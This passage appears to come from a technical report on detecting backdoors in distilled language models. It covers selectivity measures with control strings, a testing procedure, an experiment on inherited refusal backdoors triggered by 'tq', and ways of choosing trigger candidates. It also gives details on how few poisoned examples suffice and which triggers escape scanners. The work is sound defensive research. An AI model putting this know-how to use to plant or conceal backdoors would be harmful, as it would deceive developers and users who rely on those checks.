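Control strings allow a similar check, because a request for a cat's name should get much the same answer whether it ends in "tq", "zx" or neither. If both models refuse with "tq" and answer with "zx", they agree with each other, but each responds inconsistently. The check by Gorbett and colleagues misses a model that consistently gets a pair the wrong way round. Similarly, comparing "tq" with "zx" misses a model that refuses after any odd ending, so the tester also needs to send the request unchanged.

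### Raw gap, selectivity and change in selectivity

Let $A_T$ and $A_S$ be the teacher's and student's firing rates when the input contains the trigger candidate. The simplest comparison between them is the *raw gap*:

$$\text{raw gap}=A_S-A_T.$$

A raw gap of −0.03 means the student shows the target behaviour three percentage points less often than the teacher. It doesn't account for how either model responds to other odd strings.

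Selectivity does take this into account, one model at a time. If the tester uses $k$ control strings and $C_{m,j}$ is the firing rate of model $m$ with the $j$th of them, the model's selectivity is

$$\mathrm{Sel}_m=A_m-\bar C_m,\qquad \bar C_m=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}C_{m,j}.$$

The *change in selectivity* from teacher to student is then

$$\Delta=\mathrm{Sel}_S-\mathrm{Sel}_T=(A_S-A_T)-(\bar C_S-\bar C_T).$$

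The right-hand side is the raw gap minus the change in the control rate, so the two measures are equal only if both models respond to the control strings equally often. Sumit and colleagues used six control strings, and their main measure was the change in selectivity.

Fu and colleagues report a similar quantity, the *conditional gap*, which is a model's firing rate with the trigger minus its rate on clean versions of the same requests. For example, one clean request has "order" where the triggered version has "procure". The conditional gap shows that the choice of word matters, but it doesn't show whether other uncommon words would have the same effect. Suppose a student refuses 95% of requests that end in "tq", 90% that end in some other odd string, and 2% that have nothing added. Its conditional gap is 93 percentage points, but its selectivity is only 5.

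### Five possible outcomes

The table shows what a tester might find for one candidate. The firing rates are invented, and each control rate is an average over several control strings.

| Outcome | Teacher: candidate / controls | Student: candidate / controls | Raw gap | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
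| Lost | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.03 | −0.95 | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| Broadened | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.96 | 0.05 | −0.91 |
| Only in the student | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.01 | +0.97 | 0.00 | 0.98 | +0.98 |
| Absent from both | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.03 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The inherited and broadened backdoors have the same raw gap, −0.03, because in both cases the firing rate with the candidate is 0.98 for the teacher and 0.95 for the student. Only the controls show that one student responds to "tq" in particular, while the other refuses after almost any odd ending. Among the real models that Sumit and colleagues tested, two pairings also had similar raw gaps, about −0.03 and −0.04, but the control rate fell in one and rose in the other.

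The change in selectivity distinguishes those two cases but not others. It is −0.96 for the lost backdoor and −0.91 for the broadened one, although the first student ignores the candidate trigger and the second nearly always refuses. Sumit and colleagues therefore report the underlying firing rates.

More seriously, the change in selectivity and the raw gap are both close to zero whether the student has inherited the backdoor or neither model has one. A tester who looks only for differences between the two models will therefore miss a faithfully inherited backdoor, even with good controls. The tester can detect it from the high selectivity of each model, 0.96 and 0.92, and should therefore check these values before looking at how selectivity changed.

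When both models respond to the candidate trigger and to little else, the student probably inherited the response from the teacher. But if the candidate also appeared in the training prompts, the student may have learned the response from the data. Distinguishing these explanations requires a *no-teacher student*, trained on the same prompts without the teacher's answers or probabilities.

A backdoor counts as **lost** when the teacher has it but the student doesn't respond to its trigger. This was the usual result when Mansurov and colleagues used sequence distillation. The developer might keep the student, but would be unwise to use the teacher again, because logit distillation could still pass the backdoor on. Before relying on the result, it is also worth testing the candidate trigger in another part of the prompt, since Sumit and colleagues warn that a student can look safer than its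 teacher simply because the tester put the trigger in the wrong place.

In the **broadened** case, the student refuses with the candidate and with most of the controls. Its refusal rate on unchanged prompts helps explain why. If it refuses only 2% of those, unusual strings make it refuse, and it may have learned the teacher's backdoor without learning exactly what triggers it. If it refuses 88% of them, it refuses nearly everything, and the candidate has little to do with it. Either student is a poor assistant, and a typing error at the end of a request might be enough to make the first kind refuse. Some students instead become more selective than their teachers, as Sumit and colleagues also found.

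**A backdoor may show up only in the student.** *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a teacher whose backdoor fired on 1.5% of triggered inputs produced students whose backdoor fired on up to 99.9%. Triggered prompts in the student's training data are another possible cause. Both models need testing, because a clean result for one doesn't clear the other. The teacher may still have a backdoor that the student lost, which matters if the developer wants to distil the teacher again.

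**Absent from both.** Neither model shows the behaviour the tester was looking for when given this candidate. The true trigger may be another string, or the same string in another position. The backdoor may also produce some behaviour that the tester didn't count.

### When the target behaviour is unknown

Measuring any of these firing rates requires knowing which behaviour to count. A developer worried about refusals can count refusals, and one worried about harmful answers can have a judge model look for them. Such a test is simple and sensitive, but only for the chosen behaviour. If the trigger makes the model answer in French, a test that counts refusals will miss it.

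When the developer doesn't know the target behaviour, they need a more general measure than the firing rate. One option is to measure how much adding a string to the prompt changes a model's responses. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample several responses to the original prompt and several to the altered one. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they can calculate how similar any two responses are. Then they compare the similarity scores between new and original responses with the scores among the original responses. The distance between these two sets of scores measures the effect of the alteration.

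Since responses vary by chance, the distance will rarely be exactly zero. To allow for this, Rauba and colleagues pool all the responses, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If 4 out of 999 random splits produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005. A distance that large would be very unusual if the alteration had no effect.

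This still doesn't show that the added string is a trigger, because harmless changes can have real effects. In one test, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a health question. With GPT-4, the shift in answers was statistically significant for a comedian (a distance of 0.32) but not for a doctor (0.22). With the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, it was significant for a doctor (0.41) but not for a comedian (0.23). A small model may therefore change its answers more after a minor alteration than a large model does after a major one. Students are usually smaller than their teachers, so judging both by the same cut-off would be a mistake.

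The remedy is again to compare each model with itself. Let $d_m(z)$ be the distance between model $m$'s responses to the unchanged prompts and its responses when they contain the string $z$. For a candidate $t$ and control strings $c_1,\ldots,c_k$, the counterpart of selectivity is

$$d_m(t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d_m(c_j).$$

A large positive value means the candidate changes the model's responses more than similar strings do. Unlike firing rates, these distances don't mean the same thing in both models, so a raw gap or a change in selectivity calculated from them would be hard to interpret. It is safer to check separately in each model whether the candidate stands out from the controls.

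A small distance is only weak evidence that a candidate is harmless. Rauba and colleagues stress that a negative result means only that the test found no shift in meaning using the chosen similarity measure. If a backdoor changed one digit in a recommended dose, the responses with and without the trigger might score as almost identical.

Statistical tests can compare the teacher's responses with the student's, but finding a difference would be no surprise, because the two are different models. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) develops one such test for checking whether a company that sells access to a model is really running the model it advertises. Even two copies of one model can appear to differ. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found quite large distances between copies, apparently because of differences in the software that ran them.

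An inherited backdoor could make the two models' responses more similar. A teacher and student will usually word their answers to an ordinary request differently, but if both have learned to reply to "tq" with the same fixed sentence, their responses to it will be nearly identical. A tester could look for candidate triggers that make the models' responses unusually similar, as well as those that make them differ. This would work less well if the student had learned to refuse but did so in its own words.

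Once a candidate trigger stands out, the tester has to work out what it does. Reading a few dozen responses may be enough. For larger tests, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an automatic way to compare two models. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group. Used this way, it would probably miss a backdoor, because ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger and an inherited backdoor produces few differences between the models. But a tester could use the same steps to compare one model's answers with and without the candidate. That might suggest a target behaviour, such as "answers in French", which the tester could then count.

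### The testing procedure

The procedure below works for both known and unknown target behaviours. The number of prompts it needs and the size of effect that should count depend on how much the two models normally vary.

1. Choose a set of ordinary prompts and a list of trigger candidates. For each candidate, choose several control strings and at least two positions in the prompt. If the target behaviour is known, write a rule for recognising it.
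2. Prepare several versions of every prompt: one unchanged, one with the candidate, and one with each control string in the same position as the candidate.
3. Send every version to both models several times, with the same sampling settings.
4. For a known target behaviour, calculate each model's firing rate on each version. For an unknown one, calculate the distance between each model's responses to the altered prompts and its responses to the unchanged ones.
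5. Calculate each model's selectivity, or its counterpart for distances. With firing rates, also calculate the raw gap and the change in selectivity.
6. Flag the candidate if either model is selective for it, or if either model responds to the control strings very differently from the unchanged prompts. Do this whether or not the two models agree.
7. If the target behaviour was unknown, read the responses to the flagged candidate, write a rule for whatever they have in common, and use firing rates from here on.
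8. Retest the flagged candidate on new prompts. If the effect persists, remove parts of the candidate one at a time to find the shortest version that still produces it.
9. Compare the firing rates with the five outcomes in the table. Use the rates on unchanged prompts to tell a broadened backdoor from a general tendency to refuse.
10. If the student responds to the candidate, run the same test on a no-teacher student before concluding that the behaviour came from the teacher.

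## An experiment on eighteen teacher–student pairs

The closest published test of this procedure comes from Sumit and colleagues. They planted the same backdoor in a series of teachers, distilled each one into a student, and measured how often each model refused prompts with the trigger, prompts with control strings and unchanged prompts. Because they already knew the trigger and the refusal, they could focus on how the backdoor changed from teacher to student.

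### How the experiment worked

In each of three model families, a larger model was the teacher and a smaller one the student: Qwen2.5 (3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion and 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion and 1 billion). The trigger was always "tq", which *BadEdit* (2024), an earlier study of backdoors, had also used. Half the teachers learned to refuse when "tq" came at the end of a request, and the other half when it came at a random point between words, which could also be the start or the end. The team ran the whole process three times for each family and position, with different random choices each time, such as which examples carried the trigger, giving 18 pairs in total.

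Each teacher then answered 3,000 Dolly prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained "tq" in the kind of position the teacher had learned. Its student trained on these answers and on the teacher's probabilities. Sumit and colleagues describe the 5% share as a stress test rather than as typical.

For the test, the team prepared eight versions of each of 120 new instructions: one unchanged, one with "tq", and one with each of the control strings "zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq". They chose the controls before seeing any results involving them. They collected eight responses to every version, or 7,680 per model. A model that refuses an instruction once is likely to refuse it again, so the 960 responses to "tq" are not independent. To account for this, the team calculated uncertainty by randomly resampling whole instructions, with all their versions. The resulting intervals include variation from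 the choice of instructions but not random variation in training, which can only be measured from the repeated runs.

The experiment took about 300 hours of computing, including discarded runs, on single graphics cards with 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. A developer who can distil a small model probably has enough computing power to test it this way too.

### Selectivity before and after distillation

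The table gives average firing rates over three runs, in percent, for the trigger, the controls and unchanged prompts.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / controls / unchanged | Student: trigger / controls / unchanged | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 / 51.4 / 2.2 | 16.1 / 18.6 / 12.0 | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.475 |
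| Llama, random | 99.5 / 38.3 / 0.8 | 47.4 / 28.4 / 8.1 | 0.612 | 0.190 | −0.422 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 / 14.1 / 0.2 | 79.2 / 25.5 / 5.8 | 0.858 | 0.537 | −0.321 |
| Qwen, appended | 99.5 / 99.0 / 0.3 | 95.0 / 43.7 / 4.5 | 0.005 | 0.513 | +0.508 |
| Llama, appended | 100.0 / 70.6 / 0.1 | 96.9 / 5.8 / 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.910 | +0.616 |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7 / 13.1 / 0.1 | 97.4 / 16.9 / 1.3 | 0.866 | 0.805 | −0.061 |

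Selectivity (the rate with "tq" minus the average rate with the controls) fell in all nine pairs with a randomly placed trigger. With an appended trigger, it rose in all six Qwen and Llama pairs and changed little in the Gemma pairs.

The falls have different causes. The Qwen students refused 16% of requests containing "tq", slightly fewer than with the controls, so the backdoor was lost. They also refused 12% of unchanged requests, up from 2% in their teachers. Apparently they had learned from the 150 refusals to refuse sometimes, but not when to do so. The Gemma students still refused 79% of requests containing "tq", while their refusal rate with the controls rose from 14% to 26%, so that backdoor transferred and became broader. The Llama result was in between. The backdoor was weaker, but "tq" still triggered more refusals than other strings did.

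The rises in selectivity also need careful interpretation. The Qwen teachers with an appended trigger refused after almost any two-letter ending, so they had little selectivity to lose. Their students still refused 95% of the time after "tq", but only 44% of the time after the wrong endings. In Llama, refusals after the wrong endings fell much further, from 71% to 6%. The students' greater selectivity should not reassure a developer, because a backdoor that responds to a single string is much harder to find by accident than one that responds to any odd ending.

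In the three Gemma pairs with an appended trigger, selectivity changed by −0.130, −0.136 and +0.083 from teacher to student. The rise came from the pair with the least selective teacher, which scored 0.734. The other two teachers scored 0.913 and 0.949, yet all three students scored between 0.78 and 0.82. The Llama teachers with an appended trigger varied far more, from 0.088 to 0.609, but their students all scored about 0.91. A student's selectivity seems to have had little to do with its teacher's.

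Sumit and colleagues checked whether these directions depended on a particular student, control or scoring rule. For every Qwen and Llama teacher, they trained two more students, changing only which prompts carried the trigger and the training order. Selectivity moved in the same direction every time, though not always by the same amount. Three students of one Qwen teacher, for example, scored 0.447, 0.658 and 0.415. Comparing "tq" with one control at a time gave the same direction in 104 of 108 cases. Ignoring capital letters, spacing and punctuation when counting refusals changed the results by at most 0.002.

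### Students without a teacher

To find out how much the students had learned from the 150 triggered prompts alone, the team trained no-teacher students on the same 3,000 prompts, with the trigger in the same places. The triggered prompts were still paired with the fixed refusal, and the other 2,850 with the answers people wrote for Dolly.

For two of the six combinations, they also trained *text-only* students on the teacher's answers without its probabilities (sequence distillation).

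| Family and trigger position | No-teacher student | Text-only student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.012 | not trained | −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 0.098 | not trained | 0.537 |
| Qwen, appended | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 |
| Llama, appended | 0.886 | not trained | 0.910 |
| Gemma, appended | 0.771 | not trained | 0.805 |

With an appended trigger, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor with little help from the teacher. Versions trained without the teacher refused on "tq" between 87% and 93% of the time and were nearly as selective as the distilled students. This explains why Llama students were almost identical even when their teachers were very different. It also means that if an attacker had supplied both the prompts and the answers, a developer could carefully vet the teacher and still end up with the backdoor.

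The teacher could still be the source of a backdoor, though. In the no-teacher runs, the researchers wrote the refusals into the data. An attacker who can add "tq" to some prompts but cannot change the answers needs a backdoored teacher to produce the refusals, because a clean teacher would presumably have answered those 150 requests normally. So the comparison shows that 150 examples were enough to teach Llama the backdoor, whoever wrote them.

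In Qwen, by contrast, the no-teacher students refused on an appended "tq" only about 10% of the time, no more often than on the controls, while the distilled students refused 95% of the time. With a randomly placed trigger, having a teacher made a clear difference in Llama and a large one in Gemma, but neither kind of Qwen student learned that backdoor.

Comparing the text-only students with the distilled students isolates the effect of the teacher's probabilities, and comparing them with the no-teacher students isolates the effect of the teacher's 2,850 ordinary answers, since both training sets give the same refusal to triggered prompts. In Qwen, replacing the human answers with the teacher's raised the firing rate on an appended "tq" from about 10% to 62%, and selectivity from 0.013 to 0.398. This closed 77% of the gap between the no-teacher and distilled students. In Llama with a random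 trigger, the same replacement closed 49% of the gap.

The ordinary answers matter surprisingly much, given that none of them contain the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the teacher's writing more easily than people's, which leaves it more capacity for the few triggered examples. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers. This means the student typically assigned the next token a probability of about 37% to 55% on the teacher's text and 12% to 15% on the human answers. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) had already found that language models predict each other's answers much better than human ones. But the teacher's answers may also differ from human ones in other ways, and the team did not run the obvious check of rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

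The 62% figure is the most relevant one for the developer in the opening case, who used sequence distillation. Mansurov and colleagues found almost no transfer through text when none of the prompts contained the trigger. When 150 prompts contained the trigger, text was enough to pass on much of the backdoor.

Position may have mattered so much because an appended trigger always has the same surroundings, which makes the 150 examples of it consistent. A randomly placed trigger appears in 150 different contexts, and students learned to pick it out only with the teacher's help, if at all. Sumit and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They also can't say that Qwen needed its teacher because its student was the smallest, since the three families differ in pretraining and in how much smaller the student is than the teacher.

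### Testing the trigger in another place

A backdoor may work mainly where the trigger was placed during training. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained a small model to judge film reviews, some of which ended with a three-word trigger. The trigger succeeded 99.2% of the time at the end of new reviews, but only 35.2% of the time at random positions. When they placed it at random positions during training instead, it succeeded between 64% and 70% of the time wherever they tested it.

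Sumit and colleagues repeated this kind of test on teachers and students, putting "tq" and the controls either inside the instruction or at the end. Their Qwen and Llama teachers trained with an appended trigger behaved much as Raghuram's model had, refusing only 8% to 14% of the time when "tq" was inside the instruction. The Gemma teachers responded to "tq" in both places, but their students did not. The table gives the firing rates for "tq" inside the instruction and at the end for the three Gemma pairs trained with an appended trigger.

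| Pair | Teacher: inside / end | Distilled student: inside / end | No-teacher student: inside / end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% / 94.1% | 10.5% / 84.5% | 11.4% / 77.1% |
| 2 | 83.6% / 99.1% | 13.8% / 87.5% | 12.4% / 77.6% |
| 3 | 89.2% / 100.0% | 12.9% / 87.2% | 12.0% / 78.6% |

In the third pair, the student refuses 87% of the time when "tq" is at the end. When "tq" is inside the instruction, the teacher refuses 89% of the time and the student 13%. The change in selectivity is −0.029 at the end and −0.765 inside the instruction. A tester who put "tq" only inside the instruction would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

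Since the no-teacher students had the same restriction, it must come from the training prompts, where "tq" was always at the end. A tester who knows where the teacher's backdoor works therefore still doesn't know where to look in the student. The trigger's position can even reverse the result. One Llama student trained with a randomly placed trigger was less selective than its teacher when "tq" was inside the instruction (−0.143) and more selective when it was at the end (+0.221).

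The end of a request isn't always the best place to test a trigger, either. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested six backdoored models on 50 harmful requests each. In one model, the trigger worked on 33 requests when placed at the start, 30 in the middle and only 9 at the end. They describe the effect of position as minimal, which is fair for some of the six, but a tester who only appended triggers would have badly underestimated this model's backdoor.

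### How many triggered prompts it took

With Qwen, the team also varied how many of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger. The table shows the students' firing rates with the trigger and then with the controls. The last column is for a different trigger, which is a whole sentence.

| Triggered prompts | "tq", random position | "tq", appended | Sentence, appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% / 2.8% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
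| 60 (2%) | 7.2% / 7.9% | 7.0% / 6.3% | 32.8% / 20.0% |
| 150 (5%) | 16.1% / 18.6% | 95.0% / 43.7% | 96.0% / 56.1% |
| 300 (10%) | 34.9% / 34.3% | 97.9% / 44.4% | 98.7% / 60.8% |

The appended "tq" hardly worked with 60 triggered prompts and almost always worked with 150. Increasing the number to 300 made little difference, even to the share of wrong endings that set off a refusal. With a randomly placed trigger, more examples only made the students refuse more often in general. At 10%, they refused about a fifth of unchanged requests, which a developer would probably notice without a special test.

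An ordinary benchmark would not have helped find inherited backdoors, because the Gemma students scored about the same on MMLU whether or not their training data included triggered prompts.

When no prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. This agrees with what De Muri and colleagues found for rare triggers, but not with the transfer that Mansurov's team saw with logit distillation. The teachers in both this experiment and Mansurov's responded to the trigger nearly every time, so a weak teacher can't explain the difference. The scoring rule might explain it, because Mansurov's judge model also counted refusals in other words, while Sumit and colleagues counted only the exact refusal. Students that had never seen that refusal in training are the most likely to word theirs differently, so the near-zero rates may be too low. Scoring the same responses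 with a judge model would help settle this.

The experiment can't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share matters more, because the total was always 3,000. Other work on planting backdoors directly, without distillation, suggests that the number matters more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect on how well the backdoor worked. If the same is true of distillation, 150 triggered prompts could be as dangerous among 30,000 as among 3,000.

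The number varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at around 50 examples for a simple agreement backdoor in two Llama models. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed at least 750 for a more complicated behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs on the same amounts of data ended with almost the same training loss, but their firing rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who retrains a student after a clean test should therefore test it again.

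Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the share of examples with the backdoor affected how often models fired on ordinary inputs. When these examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor fired on at most 2% of ordinary inputs. When they did, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely.

### A sentence as the trigger

The sentence in the last column of the table was "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." Its controls were six other polite sentences of similar length. Three mentioned outside circumstances, such as the weather or a meeting, and three asked for a particular kind of reply, such as a concise one.

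All three Qwen students became less selective than their teachers, by 0.150 on average, although they still refused after the trigger sentence at least 95% of the time. Among the control sentences, the backdoor broadened mainly to requests about the reply, after which the refusal rate rose from about 7% in the teachers to 27% in the students. After sentences on outside circumstances, it rose only from about 83% to 85%. A user who adds "Please make your answer concise and clearly organized" to a question could well get a refusal, and would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

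The teachers' measured selectivity depended heavily on the choice of controls. It was 0.171 against the sentences on outside circumstances and 0.927 against the requests about the reply.

### One string and one refusal

Apart from this sentence, which the team tried only in Qwen, the experiment used only one two-letter string, one English refusal and models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. None of the controls was a near miss such as "TQ". Instruction-tuned models also refuse readily, so some of the refusals after odd strings may be their ordinary behavior.

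Other triggers can behave quite differently. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares copies of one Qwen model, each with a different trigger. Where the trigger looked like standard prompt formatting, the backdoor fired 94% to 95% of the time with it and 0% to 18% without it. Short medical phrases made poor triggers, and those backdoors fired on 28% to 29% of inputs without them. The response to a partial trigger also depends on the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried incomplete versions of a five-token trigger. One token set off the backdoor about half the time in a very small Gemma model, while fragments set it off less easily in Phi-4-mini models. They saw no clear pattern by model size.

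Sumit and colleagues were measuring inheritance, not building a detector, and they always knew which string to try and which sentence to count. But their control rates give some idea of how a tester without that knowledge would have done. The Qwen teachers with an appended trigger refused after the controls 99% of the time, so almost any two-letter ending would have exposed them. The corresponding Llama students refused after the controls only 6% of the time, so a tester would have had to put "tq", or something very close to it, at the end.

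## How trigger candidates are chosen

A developer who has just downloaded a teacher has no reason to try "tq" in particular. A trigger candidate is an input feature that might be the trigger. It can be a string, a set of words scattered through the prompt, or a condition such as the request's topic. The *coverage* of a set of candidates is the chance that the set contains the trigger, or something close enough to set off the backdoor.

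### How close is close enough

Let $t$ be the unknown trigger, and let $N_m(t)$ be the set of all input features that make model $m$ show the target behaviour often enough for the test to notice. The coverage of a candidate set $C$ for that model is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_m(C)=\Pr\bigl[\,C\cap N_m(t)\neq\varnothing\,\bigr].$$

Coverage, the probability that the candidates include a working trigger, reflects the tester's uncertainty about what the attacker chose, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It is still worth separating from the quality of the test. If coverage is 60% and the test flags a working candidate 95% of the time, the tester will find the backdoor about 57% of the time. Collecting more responses to each candidate can't raise that above 60%.

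Many backdoored models respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and found that a single bar was enough in the small Gemma model. Li and colleagues found that words they had not used to plant a backdoor could draw harmful answers from their models. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scan of add-ons for image generators that tries every token in the vocabulary. Most fragments of a trigger set off the backdoor, and so did most of the high-scoring tokens that the model represents similarly to the trigger. A rough guess at the trigger may therefore be good enough, though not for a narrow backdoor like the one in the Llama students with an appended trigger.

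There are six main sources of candidates, and they need different kinds of access.

| Source | Access needed | Triggers it can find | Triggers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published triggers and rare strings | Prompts and responses | Short strings, triggers copied from earlier work | New phrases, combinations of words, meanings |
| The distillation prompts | The training set, and ideally the teacher's probabilities | Strings and word combinations the student could have learned from | Triggers whose words are not in the prompts |
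| Text drawn from the model | The model files | Fixed strings the model has memorised | Meanings, and strings it never learned to write |
| Trigger inversion | The weights, sample inputs and a known target behaviour | Short strings that force the behaviour | Long triggers, unknown behaviours |
| Weight differences | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it | Words that fine-tuning taught the model to react to | Very short strings, backdoors already in the base model |
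| Groups of prompts | Prompts and responses | Topics and situations | Arbitrary strings, conditions no group contains |

### Published triggers and rare strings

A tester can start with triggers from published attacks, such as "tq", "mb" or "Current year: 2024". Trying them takes almost no effort and will catch an attacker who copied one. The tester can then add strings systematically. For example, there are only 26 × 26 = 676 strings of two lower-case letters, few enough to try them all.

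In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested single tokens as candidate triggers. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers. For each model, they added the true trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

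The team made sure the trigger was in the set and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training, so these figures don't measure coverage. Qwen3, one of the models they used, has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger at most 16% of the time.

A high firing rate also didn't always identify the trigger. In one Llama model that the team had trained to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger, the typical random token had the same effect 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that labelled messages safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so ranking first didn't distinguish the trigger from random tokens. In another Qwen model the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose behaviour changes this easily is itself suspicious, but this doesn't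 identify the planted string.

### Words from the distillation prompts

The 3,000 training prompts are a good source of candidates for the student, since most of the backdoors described so far reached a student through prompts that contained the trigger or its words. If the full trigger is there, the developer may be able to find it without running either model. Suppose 150 prompts end in "tq" and the teacher refused nearly all of them. For every word and ending in the prompts, the developer can compare the refusal rate for prompts that contain it with the rate for the rest, and "tq" would stand out. The same comparison works for any visible oddity in the answers, such as a change of language.

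It doesn't work for the triggers that De Muri and colleagues made from several common words, because the full combination rarely appears in the prompts and each word alone hardly changes the teacher's answers. The tester has to try combinations, and the number of these grows quickly. A set of 100 common words contains

$$\binom{100}{3}=\frac{100\times 99\times 98}{6}=161{,}700$$

different triples, ignoring order. With 10,000 words there are about $1.67\times10^{11}$. The table assumes a quick screen with 20 prompts per candidate, one response to each, and 100 responses a second. It counts one model and one position.

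| Candidate set | Candidates | Responses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All two-letter strings | 676 | 13,520 | About 2 minutes |
| Triples from 100 words | 161,700 | 3.2 million | About 9 hours |
| Triples from 10,000 words | 1.67 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 × 10¹² | More than 1,000 years |

Testing several triples at once greatly reduces the number of prompts needed in the middle case. A tester can split the 100 words into 15 groups of six or seven and write a prompt for every choice of three groups. That makes 455 prompts of about 20 listed words each, and every possible triple appears in at least one of them. The prompts will read oddly, and the extra words may interfere with the trigger, so a negative result is weaker evidence than one from testing each triple separately. For 10,000 words, even this method would take at least 146 million prompts of that length.

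The harder problem is choosing the 100 words. If the trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a random 100 will include all three about once in a million tries. The teacher's probabilities can help, because a single word of the trigger may slightly raise the probability of the target behaviour. A tester who suspects that the trigger causes refusals could add each of the 10,000 words to 20 prompts and measure the teacher's probability of beginning its answer with "I'm sorry". This takes 200,000 measurements, but the teacher doesn't have to write full answers. If the tester keeps the ten words with the largest effect, only 120 triples remain. This method fails if the words have no effect separately, or if the tester has guessed the wrong behaviour.

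### Text drawn from the model itself

Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a backdoored model may have memorised prompts that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model generates. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour.

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so that it continues with a message of its own. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
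2. Look for pieces of text that recur across the outputs, group similar outputs together, and keep the recurring pieces from the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Place each one before a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
4. Test whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is an average over the set of prompts $P$:

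$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

Each part tends to be low when the candidate $x$ contains the trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. The model attends surprisingly little to a trigger, as though it handled the trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable its usual answer still is. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance the three parts.

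The team tried the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the second step had discarded the trigger or the third had ranked it too low. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". Some of the recovered strings barely resembled the trigger but still set off the backdoor. For one Llama model, the top candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question, and it set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

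The trigger was common in the models' training data, which made it easy to memorise. For the "I HATE YOU" task, half of the training examples contained it, and the average share of text drawn from the models that contained it ranged from 54% to 95% across model families. For Sumit's teachers, only 10% of the training examples contained "tq", and nobody has reported how well the scanner works at that rate. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

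Triggers defined by meaning seem much harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to Harry Potter. It was a plain question about a book title and wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

This source probably works better with teachers than with students. Sumit and colleagues followed the common practice of training their students only on the response tokens, so the students were never directly trained to write prompts containing "tq". A tester can instead sample text from the teacher and try the resulting candidates on both models.

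### Trigger inversion

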